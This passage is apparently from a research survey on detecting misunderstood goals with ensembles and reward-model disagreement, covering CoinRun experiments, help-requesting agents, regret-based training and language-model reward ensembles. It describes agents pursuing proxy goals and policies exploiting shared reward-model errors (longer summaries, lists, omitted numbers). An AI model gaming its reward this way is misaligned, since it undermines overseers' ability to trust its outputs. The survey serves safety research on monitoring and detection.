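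Near a training example, a member's output is approximately its output on that example plus its gradient times the distance moved. The predictions of members with different gradients therefore diverge as inputs move away from the training data.

The next table shows the best member's accuracy on each part of the four-image collages. The last row gives a rough upper limit for each part, which is the accuracy of a network trained when only that part was informative.

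| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Animal or vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks, new seeds only | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks, gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| One informative part | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

DivDis came fairly close with only four heads, but it also had unlabelled collages in which the four parts no longer matched.

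The gradient penalty seems to be less reliable on larger inputs. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, their version of the method no longer found any useful feature except the digit. Their version also scored only 33.4% on the worst group of bird photographs. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find a robust predictor. If the ensemble has too few members, one may mix reliable and misleading features, and if it has too many, several may each learn only part of the robust predictor.

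### Classifiers for sub-goals

The closest application to goal understanding is *Learning Transferable Sub-Goals by Hypothesizing Generalizing Features*, by de Mello Koch, Bagaria and colleagues (2025). They train several classifiers to recognise when an agent has reached a sub-goal, and reward the agent when a classifier detects that it has. If a robot has only ever opened a cupboard with a red ball inside, the sub-goal might be an open door or a visible red ball. Each classifier should learn a different interpretation of the sub-goal.

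They use D-BAT, a method that penalises agreement on unlabelled data directly. If two classifiers give success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty is

$$-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)\big).$$

It is 1.71 when both probabilities are 0.9, and 0.20 when one is 0.9 and the other 0.1.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the sub-goal was to reach the bottom of a ladder. De Mello Koch and colleagues gave six classifiers labelled images from the starting room and unlabelled images from two other rooms. Maps of the pixels that influenced each classifier showed that one relied on the ladder and the player, while another relied mainly on lava below the floor. Both features matched the labels in the starting room, but only the ladder would identify the sub-goal in a room without lava.

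When the classifiers had labels from only one ladder, the ensemble's best member was about 20 percentage points more accurate than a single network. A plain ensemble, with the diversity penalty set to zero, was equally accurate on average. The penalty helped more when agents trained on the classifiers' rewards, because those agents stopped closer to the correct place. This advantage largely disappeared when the classifiers had labels from more ladders.

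In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, the agent had to pick the red key out of three, unlock a door and reach a target. De Mello Koch and colleagues defined five sub-goals and trained three classifiers for each, which gave the agent 15 skills to choose from. This agent learned to reach the target consistently, while two standard agents that chose individual movements failed. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the diversity penalty contributed, because the successful agent started with useful sub-goals that the others lacked, and there was no plain ensemble for comparison.

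The agent learned which classifiers were useful by trying their skills and observing the reward from the environment. A warning system would have to compare the classifiers before the agent acted, and the experiments did not test this kind of comparison.

### Finding examples that separate the goals

DivDis and D-BAT make ensemble members differ usefully only if the unlabelled data contain situations that distinguish the possible goals. But engineers who had CoinRun levels with the coin somewhere other than the end could often label a few of them and resolve the ambiguity directly.

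A simulator can generate many situations without anyone knowing in advance which ones matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar point about training environments, but say that other assumptions may be needed if no situation available before deployment separates the true goal from its proxy. An agent could also collect unlabelled observations in a new setting and retrain the heads before pursuing its goal. This would delay every unfamiliar task, and the agent would need a safe way to collect the observations.

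Rubinstein and colleagues avoid the need for new data by making members disagree on hard training examples. They multiply the D-BAT penalty on each example by a weight that grows with the ensemble's error. This works for photographs, some of which are ambiguous even in the original data. But in CoinRun's original levels, even a hard example would have the coin at the right-hand end, so the penalty would give members no particular reason to learn "get the coin".

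Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that vary widely across people's demonstrations, assuming that people keep a feature consistent when the demonstrations specify it well. The robot then describes the uncertain features in words and asks for demonstrations that address them. In CoinRun, touching the coin and reaching the end would both look consistent, so this test would probably miss the ambiguity about which one is the goal.

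Suitable situations must also occur in the right proportions. Benoit and colleagues varied how often the misleading feature matched the true label in the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the two never matched and DivDis when they matched half the time, which is consistent with the CoinRun table. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from the best proportion. Engineers would rarely know this proportion for a goal that nobody had identified as ambiguous.

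Adding members did not improve the best D-BAT member's score on the bird photographs, which was 57.1% with either two members or five. Benoit and colleagues also prove that, for $n$ new examples with two possible labels, there can be $2n-1$ models that all fit the training data, of which any two agree on at most half of the new examples, and none does better than guessing.

A warning system has an easier task than Armstrong and colleagues' later agent ACE, which had to find the right CoinRun goal as well as notice the ambiguity. A warning system only needs its members to disagree, even if none of them is right. But the proof also shows that disagreement alone means little, because a flexible network can produce it without learning any sensible alternative goal.

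### Disagreement about familiar goals

The lava classifier would reject the foot of a ladder in a room without lava, even though a person would recognise the sub-goal immediately. This disagreement would reflect a real gap in the data, because the labelled images had not ruled out lava as part of the goal, but as a warning to an operator it would usually be a false alarm. A stronger penalty will tend to produce more such disagreements.

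Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, describe the trade-off for images. Members must differ enough to detect new classes without also disagreeing about familiar ones. The method starts with a trained classifier and an unlabelled batch that contains both familiar and new classes. Each member trains further on the labelled data and the batch, giving every image in the batch the same arbitrary label, which is different for each member. Members learn the false label quickly for new images but more slowly for familiar ones, because similar labelled images contradict it. Training stops when accuracy on held-out familiar images peaks, before the members learn the false labels for familiar images too.

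In one test, five classes of photograph were familiar and five were new. The method had an AUC of 0.89 at telling them apart, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble. A threshold that caught 95% of the new images also flagged 43% of the familiar ones, compared with 61% for the ordinary ensemble. The improvement is substantial, but 43% is still far too many false alarms for an agent that receives mostly familiar goals.

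The same idea might work for reward models. One member would be trained to classify every outcome under a new instruction as a success, and another to classify every outcome as a failure, while both also fit the labelled data. If the instruction only recombined familiar words, fitting that data should keep their scores close together. If it contained an unknown word, the data would do little to prevent the scores from diverging, so this method might also detect goals for which ordinary members all give scores near zero.

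Some disagreement on familiar cases is tolerable if unfamiliar ones produce more. Rubinstein and colleagues found that their best five-member ensemble for detecting corrupted photographs gave five different answers even to ordinary ones. A softer count, which uses the members' probabilities instead of only their top answers, was 3.98 for ordinary photographs and 4.46 for badly corrupted ones, so a threshold between the two could still help distinguish them. Their best ensemble for detecting new kinds of object gave 1.36 distinct answers on familiar images and more than four on unfamiliar ones. These figures are favourable because they come from the ensembles that did best on the unfamiliar test images.

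Engineers would have to choose the penalty strength, $\lambda_1$, without seeing the goals the agent will later misunderstand. They could train ensembles with several values of $\lambda_1$, set each ensemble's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, and keep the ensemble that misses the fewest withheld goals. An ensemble whose members disagree about everything would need a very high threshold to reach that rate, so it would miss more withheld goals than one whose members differ mainly where the labels leave the goal open.

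## Detection experiments in CoinRun

Altered CoinRun levels are a good test of a warning signal because experimenters know which goals were consistent with the original levels. No published experiment appears to have trained an ensemble of reward models on the original levels and then measured how much the models disagreed after the coin was moved. The closest experiments either recovered alternative rewards from images of altered levels or tested when an agent should ask for help.

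### Recovering both rewards

Armstrong and colleagues presented ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, two years after Armstrong asked for a method that could produce both "get the coin" and "go right". The ACE agent first trained on the original levels and recorded which situations earned a reward. Each record combined the last two images, which together show how the character is moving, with a grey bar whose shade encoded the action. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place, where it received no reward. It moved mainly right and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compared these images with the records from the original levels and produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

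Armstrong and colleagues used the candidates in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of both. For the other agent, a person compared two images, one scoring high under each candidate, and chose the image that showed the right outcome. This agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on altered levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward. The table compares both agents with a standard agent, which had trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 original levels, and with a baseline that moved or jumped right at random.

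| Agent | Information about altered levels | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward movement | None | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | Unlabelled images | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, one candidate | Unlabelled images and one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline is high because the coin often lies on the way to the end. The standard agent's small advantage over the baseline may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it isn't evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and took the coin.

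The tests used 50,000 levels, so the choice of levels adds only about 0.2 percentage points of error to each figure. It is harder to rule out that the agents' results differ because of variation between training runs, which Armstrong and colleagues don't report, or because the ACE agent had trained on altered levels and the standard agent had not. Training a control agent on the same altered levels, but with "go right" as its reward, would show how much the extra training contributed.

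The prudent agent's lower score may be partly due to its reward. Taking the coin ends the level, so an agent that values both goals can do best by reaching the end first and then going back for the coin. The detour gives it more chances to die before it gets the coin.

ACE is the best evidence so far that a system can recover both interpretations of the CoinRun goal without rewards from the altered levels. But the algorithm is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues say only that it uses unlabelled data and diversification, so other researchers cannot establish why it worked. ACE also had to explore the altered levels first. Moving right to explore did no harm in CoinRun, but a robot with an unclear instruction may have no equally safe way to collect images.

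Armstrong and colleagues already knew that there were two goals when ACE produced two candidates, so the experiment also did not test whether ACE can warn engineers that a goal is ambiguous. To use ACE as a detector, engineers would also have to run it where training leaves only one possible goal and check that the candidates agree.

### When agents asked for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested, without reward models, whether a standard CoinRun agent could use its own uncertainty to recognise trouble. They trained a novice on original levels and an expert on altered ones. At each time step on an altered level, the novice could act alone or request the expert's action. They ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared how often the novice got the coin when the methods asked equally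 often.

Five of the methods measured uncertainty about the next action. They used the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action the novice picked, the network's raw scores for those two actions, and the entropy of the action distribution. The thresholds came from values recorded on the original levels. For example, the novice might ask for help whenever its highest action probability fell below the 20th percentile of those values.

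With that threshold, the novice asked for help at close to 20% of steps on altered levels, and thresholds set at other percentiles gave asking rates just as close to the expected ones. Moving the coin therefore hardly changed the novice's overall uncertainty, even though its actions now served the wrong goal.

All five methods did better than no help, by similar amounts, but the novice asked for help late. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin along the way.

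Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector. It trains a network to map familiar observations into a small sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. One version received the raw image, and another received the novice's features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its policy network. The feature version did clearly better than the five uncertainty measures, while the image version did only slightly better.

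But requesting expert help at random, with the same probability at every step, also beat the uncertainty measures and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because they came throughout the level, so the expert could guide the novice before it passed the coin. The feature-based detector also triggered requests throughout the level, and the researchers found no link between those requests and the coin's appearance.

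### A rule based on elapsed time

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes the CoinRun results of a follow-up study led by Pavel Czempin, which was still under submission in 2026. In this version, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the novice asks for help. The baseline asks for help at random, either at the start of a level or not at all.

Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asks for help when the probability of its most likely action is low. In the other, called Heuristic, it asks with a fixed probability at every time step. Deep SVDD and a method called Ensemble did no better than the random baseline. Plaut doesn't specify what the ensemble's members predict and groups the method with general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, so the result is discouraging for ensembles but doesn't test reward models.

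Heuristic ignores the images and asks with a fixed probability at each step, so the chance that it has asked grows with time. If that probability is 0.5%, the novice has a 22% chance of having asked after 50 steps and a 92% chance after 500. A novice that happens to take the coin on its way finishes early and seldom asks, while one that misses the coin waits at the wall until it asks or runs out of time. Trinh and colleagues had used the same rule as their random baseline, which helps explain why that baseline was so hard to beat.

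The longer handover probably also explains why low action probability became a useful signal. A request at the wall helped little when the expert took only one action, but an expert that kept control could walk back to the coin.

Both methods depend on the wrong goal being harmless. Plaut acknowledges this for Heuristic and suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. A request at the wall would then be useless. The change would also make CoinRun a fairer test of a reward ensemble, whose main advantage would be scoring the coin and the wall before the agent reaches either.

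### What the policy's features left out

To find out why the detectors missed the coin, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies whose only decision was when to hand control to the expert. These policies trained on the altered levels with the expert available, so they show how well a detector could do with a given input but are not practical detectors. One received the raw images and the other received the novice's features. Both did much better than every earlier method, and better than the expert alone.

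The policy that used raw images asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. The policy that used features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. This second policy tended to ask near ledges, where the expert's choice of jump mattered and the coin was often located in the altered levels. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features did not represent the coin. This is plausible, because in the original levels the novice could earn every reward by heading for the end, and recognising the coin would not have improved its choice of action.

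However, this evidence is indirect. The features might still contain a faint trace of the coin, which the policy might have ignored because asking near ledges already worked well. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin and the wall at the end were both among the pixels that most affected their CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward. A more direct test would train a small classifier to predict from the features whether the coin is in view.

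Raw observations also helped in experiments in other environments. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) trained policies of the same kind in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. In 15 of them, adding raw observations to the input gave better results than using only the novice's features or action probabilities. The advantage shrank where the observations were complex and the features rich. The study's CoinRun test made the levels harder but did not move the coin, so its results are better evidence about lost skill than about an undetermined goal.

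Danesh and colleagues compared 23 practical methods and found no consistent winner. Even the most successful one came first in only three environments. Asking at random again did surprisingly well.

### Reward ensembles built on features or images

Engineers might be tempted to build a reward ensemble on top of the policy's features, because the agent computes them anyway and small scoring networks are cheap to train. Member $j$ would then give state $s$ the score

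$$r_j(s)=h_j(\phi(s)),$$

where $\phi$ is the policy's fixed feature network and $h_j$ is the member's own scoring network. Let $s$ be an image with a coin halfway through the level and $s'$ the same image without it. If the features omit the coin, $\phi(s)=\phi(s')$, and every member must give both images the same score.

No choice of scoring networks $h_j$ can restore information that $\phi$ has removed, whether the networks are varied through new random seeds, resampled data or a penalty on similarity. Without information about the coin, the ensemble would lack the goal "get the coin", however many members it had. Its members could still disagree about ledges or walls, but that disagreement would have nothing to do with the coin.

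If the features kept a faint trace of the coin, a penalty on similarity might push one member to use it. But letting each member learn its own features from the images would be safer.

A member that sees raw images can learn "get the coin", but the images don't make this likely. The coin covers few pixels, while backgrounds, ground colours and monsters vary a lot, and Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is why anomaly detection on images did so poorly. The policy that learned to ask for help when the coin appeared had a strong incentive, because the expert's help on altered levels earned it rewards. Reward models trained on the original levels have no such incentive, and simplicity bias could lead all of them to base their scores on the position of the character or the wall.

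ACE started from images too, but it also had unlabelled images of altered levels, where the coin was separated from the wall. DivDis needs the same kind of data and has a published algorithm, so it would be a good candidate for an open version of the experiment. The test should compare disagreement on the altered levels with disagreement on new unaltered levels, and include an ordinary ensemble trained on the same images.

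### The policy's goal and the reward model's goal

If such an ensemble works and its members disagree about whether the coin or the end of the level counts as success, engineers know that the evidence was ambiguous. They still don't know which goal the policy acquired, because the standard CoinRun policy learned to run right even though it was trained on the true reward.

Parts of the same agent can generalise differently. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with two learned parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

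They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, whereas an actor that sought what the critic valued would have stopped there or come back. The critic had learned to value being at the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although both had trained on the same rewards in the same run. A separately trained reward model could easily differ from the policy too.

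An ensemble can agree and be correct while the policy pursues the wrong goal. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests, but was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

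Reward models should have little trouble with this task. In the training record, the agent often picks up a key and earns nothing, so the ensemble members should all learn that only chests earn reward. Their agreement would be justified, but an operator would be wrong to take it as evidence about the policy.

A policy's goal can also depend on the order of its training. Brown and Young found that when two successive goals shared a colour or shape, agents valued the shared feature more, and the second goal's new feature much less, than they otherwise would have. Swapping the two stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences. Reward models trained on pooled and shuffled data from both stages could not predict this difference, because the data would not show the order. Brown and Young instead predict preferences from the training history, using a model that simulates how a few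 underlying variables change during training. Its predictions were accurate in their mazes, but nobody has shown that it works for more complex agents.

The more direct approach is to test the policy. An ensemble could help because its members supply candidate goals and their disagreement points to situations where those goals conflict. Engineers could run the policy in simulated versions of these situations and compute its return under each member. A policy that scores high under "go right" and low under "get the coin" has probably learned to go right. These scores need to be compared with a baseline. The standard agent got the coin 59% of the time, but random rightward movement got it 55.5% of the time, so the agent's success rate is little evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

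Choosing the correct reward model doesn't fix the policy either. "Get the coin" and "go right" give the same reward on the original levels, so retraining on those levels would not push the policy to change. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by continuing the agent's training on altered levels.

### Choosing training levels by regret

If engineers can produce altered levels and reward the agent correctly in them, they may be able to prevent the failure instead of detecting it. How much variety this takes depends on the task. Shah and colleagues found that CoinRun agents learned to get coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%. Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese in a maze over a growing region around one corner, and the agent relied on the location until the region was quite large.

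Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method that searches for the useful levels automatically. For a policy $\pi$ and a level $\ell$, let $V(\pi,\ell)$ be the expected return under the true reward. The policy's regret is its shortfall from the best possible return,

$$\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\ell)-V(\pi,\ell).$$

Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the mix of levels that maximises the policy's regret, and training looks for the policy that minimises this worst-case regret.

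In the earlier example, standard training could produce a mouse that ignored the cheese, because the cheese was outside the corner in only one in 200 mazes. An adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese outside the corner. If the mouse gets no reward there and could have got 1, its regret is 1, far above the tolerated 0.01.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When the policy can observe the whole level, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after deployment. The guarantee covers only levels available to the adversary.

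Practical methods approximate this search. One keeps a store of levels where the policy's estimated regret is high and trains the policy on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the stored levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both with standard training in three grid mazes, but not in CoinRun. They varied the share of levels that distinguished the true goal from its proxy.

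With standard training, agents learned the proxy in two of the mazes unless about 10% of levels distinguished the goals, while in the third maze 1% was enough. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less. When ACCEL could compute the best possible return exactly, it succeeded in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

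Researchers can rarely calculate the best possible return exactly outside small mazes, so in practice they estimate it from the highest return an agent has achieved on the level. This worked badly in a maze with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than standard training. Levels with few chests distinguished the goals, but agents seldom achieved a high return on them by chance. The estimated regret for these levels was therefore too low, and the adversary tended to overlook them.

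The adversary also needs a source of distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL had to find them in the training mix. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original mix contained none.

Minimax-regret training requires a true reward that is reliable in unusual levels, whereas ACE needed only images and one human choice. Suppose engineers used a learned reward for reaching the end of a CoinRun level. An agent that always ran right would have no regret under that reward wherever the adversary put the coin, so the search would find nothing to correct.

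A reward ensemble might help with this weakness, though nobody appears to have tried it. The adversary could search for levels where policies that score well under one member score badly under another, and a person could judge the outcomes before the agent trained on those levels. This would work only if at least one member had learned to reward collecting the coin.

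## Reward ensembles for language models: does disagreement track error?

Researchers have trained many ensembles of reward models to score language models' replies, with the prompt as the goal and the reply as the outcome. The reward models in these ensembles have up to about three billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026 but far larger than any model used in a maze or a platform game.

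However, these studies provide little evidence about unfamiliar goals. In most of them, every prompt asks for the same kind of thing, such as a summary of a forum post. The replies become unfamiliar instead, because training moves the policy away from the replies that people judged. A detector of misunderstood goals needs disagreement to be higher on prompts with unfamiliar goals, and few of these experiments tested for that.

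### Members that share a pretrained model

In 2022, Gleave and Irving measured how well disagreement tracked error. They trained one reward model on all their human comparisons of summaries and treated its probabilities as the truth. They trained an ensemble on part of the data, with labels drawn at random from those probabilities. Because they knew exactly how noisy each label was, they could separate the noise from the ensemble's own errors. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability.

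The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. If the two followed a two-dimensional bell curve, a detector that flagged the tenth of pairs with the most disagreement would catch about a quarter of the tenth with the largest errors, compared with a tenth of them if it flagged the same number of pairs at random.

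Disagreement also did not help in choosing which comparisons to label. Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and revealed the human label for the one on which ensemble members disagreed most, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Gleave and Irving caution that summarisation is a narrow task, in which random choice may be hard to beat, and that a fixed pool of comparisons may contain few very informative ones.

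The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so the problem was the spread around the average. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to that model, but this also keeps the members similar. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead. They also guessed, from the slow improvement between three and 42 members, that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough.

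### Separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the first suggestion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times on the same data, which gave 25 reward models. They repeated this at three model sizes. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles without adding unsupported claims.

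The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But their scores diverged when one model picked the best of several candidate summaries and the others scored its choice. The table gives the average scores for the largest models.

| Candidate summaries | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
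|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model chose a summary from 64 candidates, it rated that summary 0.53 higher than models from other pretraining runs did. Models from the same pretraining run rated the summary only 0.25 lower than the choosing model did, so they repeated about half of the apparent overrating. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would miss that half.

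This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not repeat the correlation measurement, so it is unclear how much separate pretraining would raise the correlation above 0.36. Their five pretrained models also had the same architecture and learned from the same collection of web text. Disagreement among them can't reveal an error that comes from the architecture, the web text or the human judgements.

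### Ten heads on one body

Pretraining several models is expensive, so some researchers share nearly all the weights among the members of an ensemble. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) describe an ensemble of ten "independently trained" reward models based on Gemma, a small open language model from Google. According to the appendix, however, they trained a single reward model, attached nine more scoring heads, froze the body and trained only the heads. Each head is one linear layer with 2,048 weights, so the ten have 20,480 trainable weights in a model of about two billion.

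Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the features that the shared body computes from prompt $x$ and reply $y$, and let $w_j$ be the weights of head $j$. Its score is $w_j\cdot\phi(x,y)$, and the variance of the ten scores is

$$\phi(x,y)^{\top}C\,\phi(x,y),$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. Once training ends, $C$ is fixed, and disagreement can change only if the features do. If the body maps an unfamiliar prompt to the same features as a familiar one, the heads will disagree no more than usual. The same problem would affect a CoinRun ensemble built on policy features that omit the coin.

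The ten heads disagreed a lot. The variance of their scores ranged from about 3 to 14 on replies that the benchmark marked as the better of two. The gap between the better and the worse reply also varied between heads, so the disagreement can't come only from constants that each head adds to its scores. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the heads learned meaningfully different preferences.

Much of the spread may instead be left over from the heads' random starting values. Fitting a linear head to fixed features is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in different local solutions. Heads trained for long enough on the same data should end up scoring that data alike, up to a constant. But these heads trained for 2,060 steps at a very low learning rate, which by a rough calculation can move a weight by 0.01 or 0.02. Common random starting values for a layer of this size are about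 as large. Spread left over from the start would mostly measure the length of the feature vector and would be a poor measure of how unfamiliar the reply is.

Banerjee and colleagues did not check whether the heads disagreed more where they were wrong, but they did show that the variance can be useful in training. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with the ordinary penalty for moving away from the original model and 80 with a penalty multiplied by the heads' variance. According to a separate reward model, 29% of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty ended up worse than the original model, compared with 5% of those trained with the variance-weighted penalty. The two groups' average rewards did not differ significantly.

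However, if the variance was above 3 for most replies, as it was on the benchmarks, the second penalty was also several times stronger overall. A stronger penalty would make the policies more uniform even if the variance were unrelated to error. Shuffling the variances between replies would separate the two effects, because the average penalty would stay the same.

### Training a policy against the ensemble

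Training a policy on the ensemble's scores amounts to a search for replies that score high. A reply can score high because it is good or because the members overrate it. Averaging does not reduce errors that all members share, so the search favours replies that they all overrate.

An ensemble can overrate the reply a policy selects without its members disagreeing more than usual. Suppose the true quality of candidate replies has a standard deviation of 1. Four reward models share one error, and each has a further error of its own, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed. If a policy returns the best of 1,000 candidates by average score, the ensemble will overrate the winner by about 0.88 on average, of which 0.71 comes from the shared error. Yet the expected disagreement about the winner is the same as for a candidate picked at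 random, because under these assumptions the spread of the members' scores is independent of their average.

Real errors are less regular, and they probably grow as replies become stranger. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tracked disagreement in practice in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Instead of human judges, they used a seven-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, to label pairs of answers. They then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. The five members of each ensemble shared a pretrained model and a dataset and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human judges disagree.

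They were studying overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true score starts to fall. They compared three ways of combining the members' scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ for a reply: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance,

$$\bar R-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

In one set of tests, reward models picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. All three ensemble rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final true score over that of a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation. The mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy, since a single member that badly overrates an answer can pull the mean up.

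Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising variance among its members' rewards reduced overoptimisation, but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large to stop overoptimisation, and it then reduced performance considerably.

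When the policy trained on the mean score in these runs, the variance between members almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. Unlike in the bell-curve example, disagreement rose as the policy moved towards answers that some members overrated, which is encouraging for using disagreement as a warning signal.

However, label noise made the variance much higher even before the policy changed. A threshold set on clean labels could therefore flag nearly everything if the ensemble were trained on noisy labels.

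When the reward included the variance penalty, variance grew by only about 20% with noisy labels, and the policy did better. But training now pushed the policy to keep variance low, so low variance could mean either that the answers were good or that all five members overrated them. Engineers who want both a penalty and a warning could use some members for the reward and reserve others for monitoring, though the monitors would still miss any errors they share with the rest.

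A similar problem can arise without any policy training. When a detector checks the highest mean score among the outcomes it searches, searching more outcomes makes it more likely to find one that every ensemble member happens to overrate. A goal that should have been flagged would then pass.

### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements instead of the model-generated labels that Coste and colleagues had used, and got less favourable results. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best of 64 Reddit summaries above an unselected summary from the policy. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five of the largest reward models.

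| Scored by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The mean usually did as well, or nearly as well, as any other rule, and the more cautious rules helped only with smaller models. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward was still rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with separately pretrained ensembles. The judge had learned from the same data as the ensembles, so it may have made the same mistakes. A second judge, a prompted language model that had not seen the data, also favoured ensembles but detected more overoptimisation.

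The members' rankings of replies also grew less alike as reinforcement learning went on, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak. So disagreement rose in this study too. But Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that the policies acquired anyway, because every member rewarded them:

- Helpful replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the human data had the list format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, about half of the replies did.
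- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specifics has less in it to get wrong.

Separate pretraining did not prevent any of these. It barely helped on the news task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that writing less was such a simple way to score well that every reward model rewarded it.

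They attribute the missing disagreement to how ensembles behave in general. Members tend to differ near the boundary between good and bad examples, because the data only loosely determine where it lies. Far from the data, the members may all extrapolate in the same direction.

How much of this a detector picks up depends partly on how it measures disagreement. Suppose four members score a summary at 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 times its extra length, and we use each member's score to compute the probability that a person would prefer it to a summary of normal length. At one unit of extra length, the four probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.031. At five units, all four are close to 1 and their standard deviation falls to 0.006, while that of the raw scores has grown from 0.16 to 0.79. A detector that compares probabilities would therefore find less disagreement about the longer summary,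 even though that summary is worse. Comparing raw scores works better in this example, but it would also fail if the four multiples were equal.

### More disagreement, closer to the data

Disagreement can fail to measure even distance from the training data. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report one such case, from June 2026, in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model on human preferences, with a weak, medium or strong penalty for departing from the original model. They then trained each version further on school maths problems, using the mean score of three smaller reward models as the reward. Those reward models had learned from general preference data, so the maths prompts differed somewhat from their training data.

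| Penalty in the first stage | Distance from the reward models' data | Mean disagreement | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|
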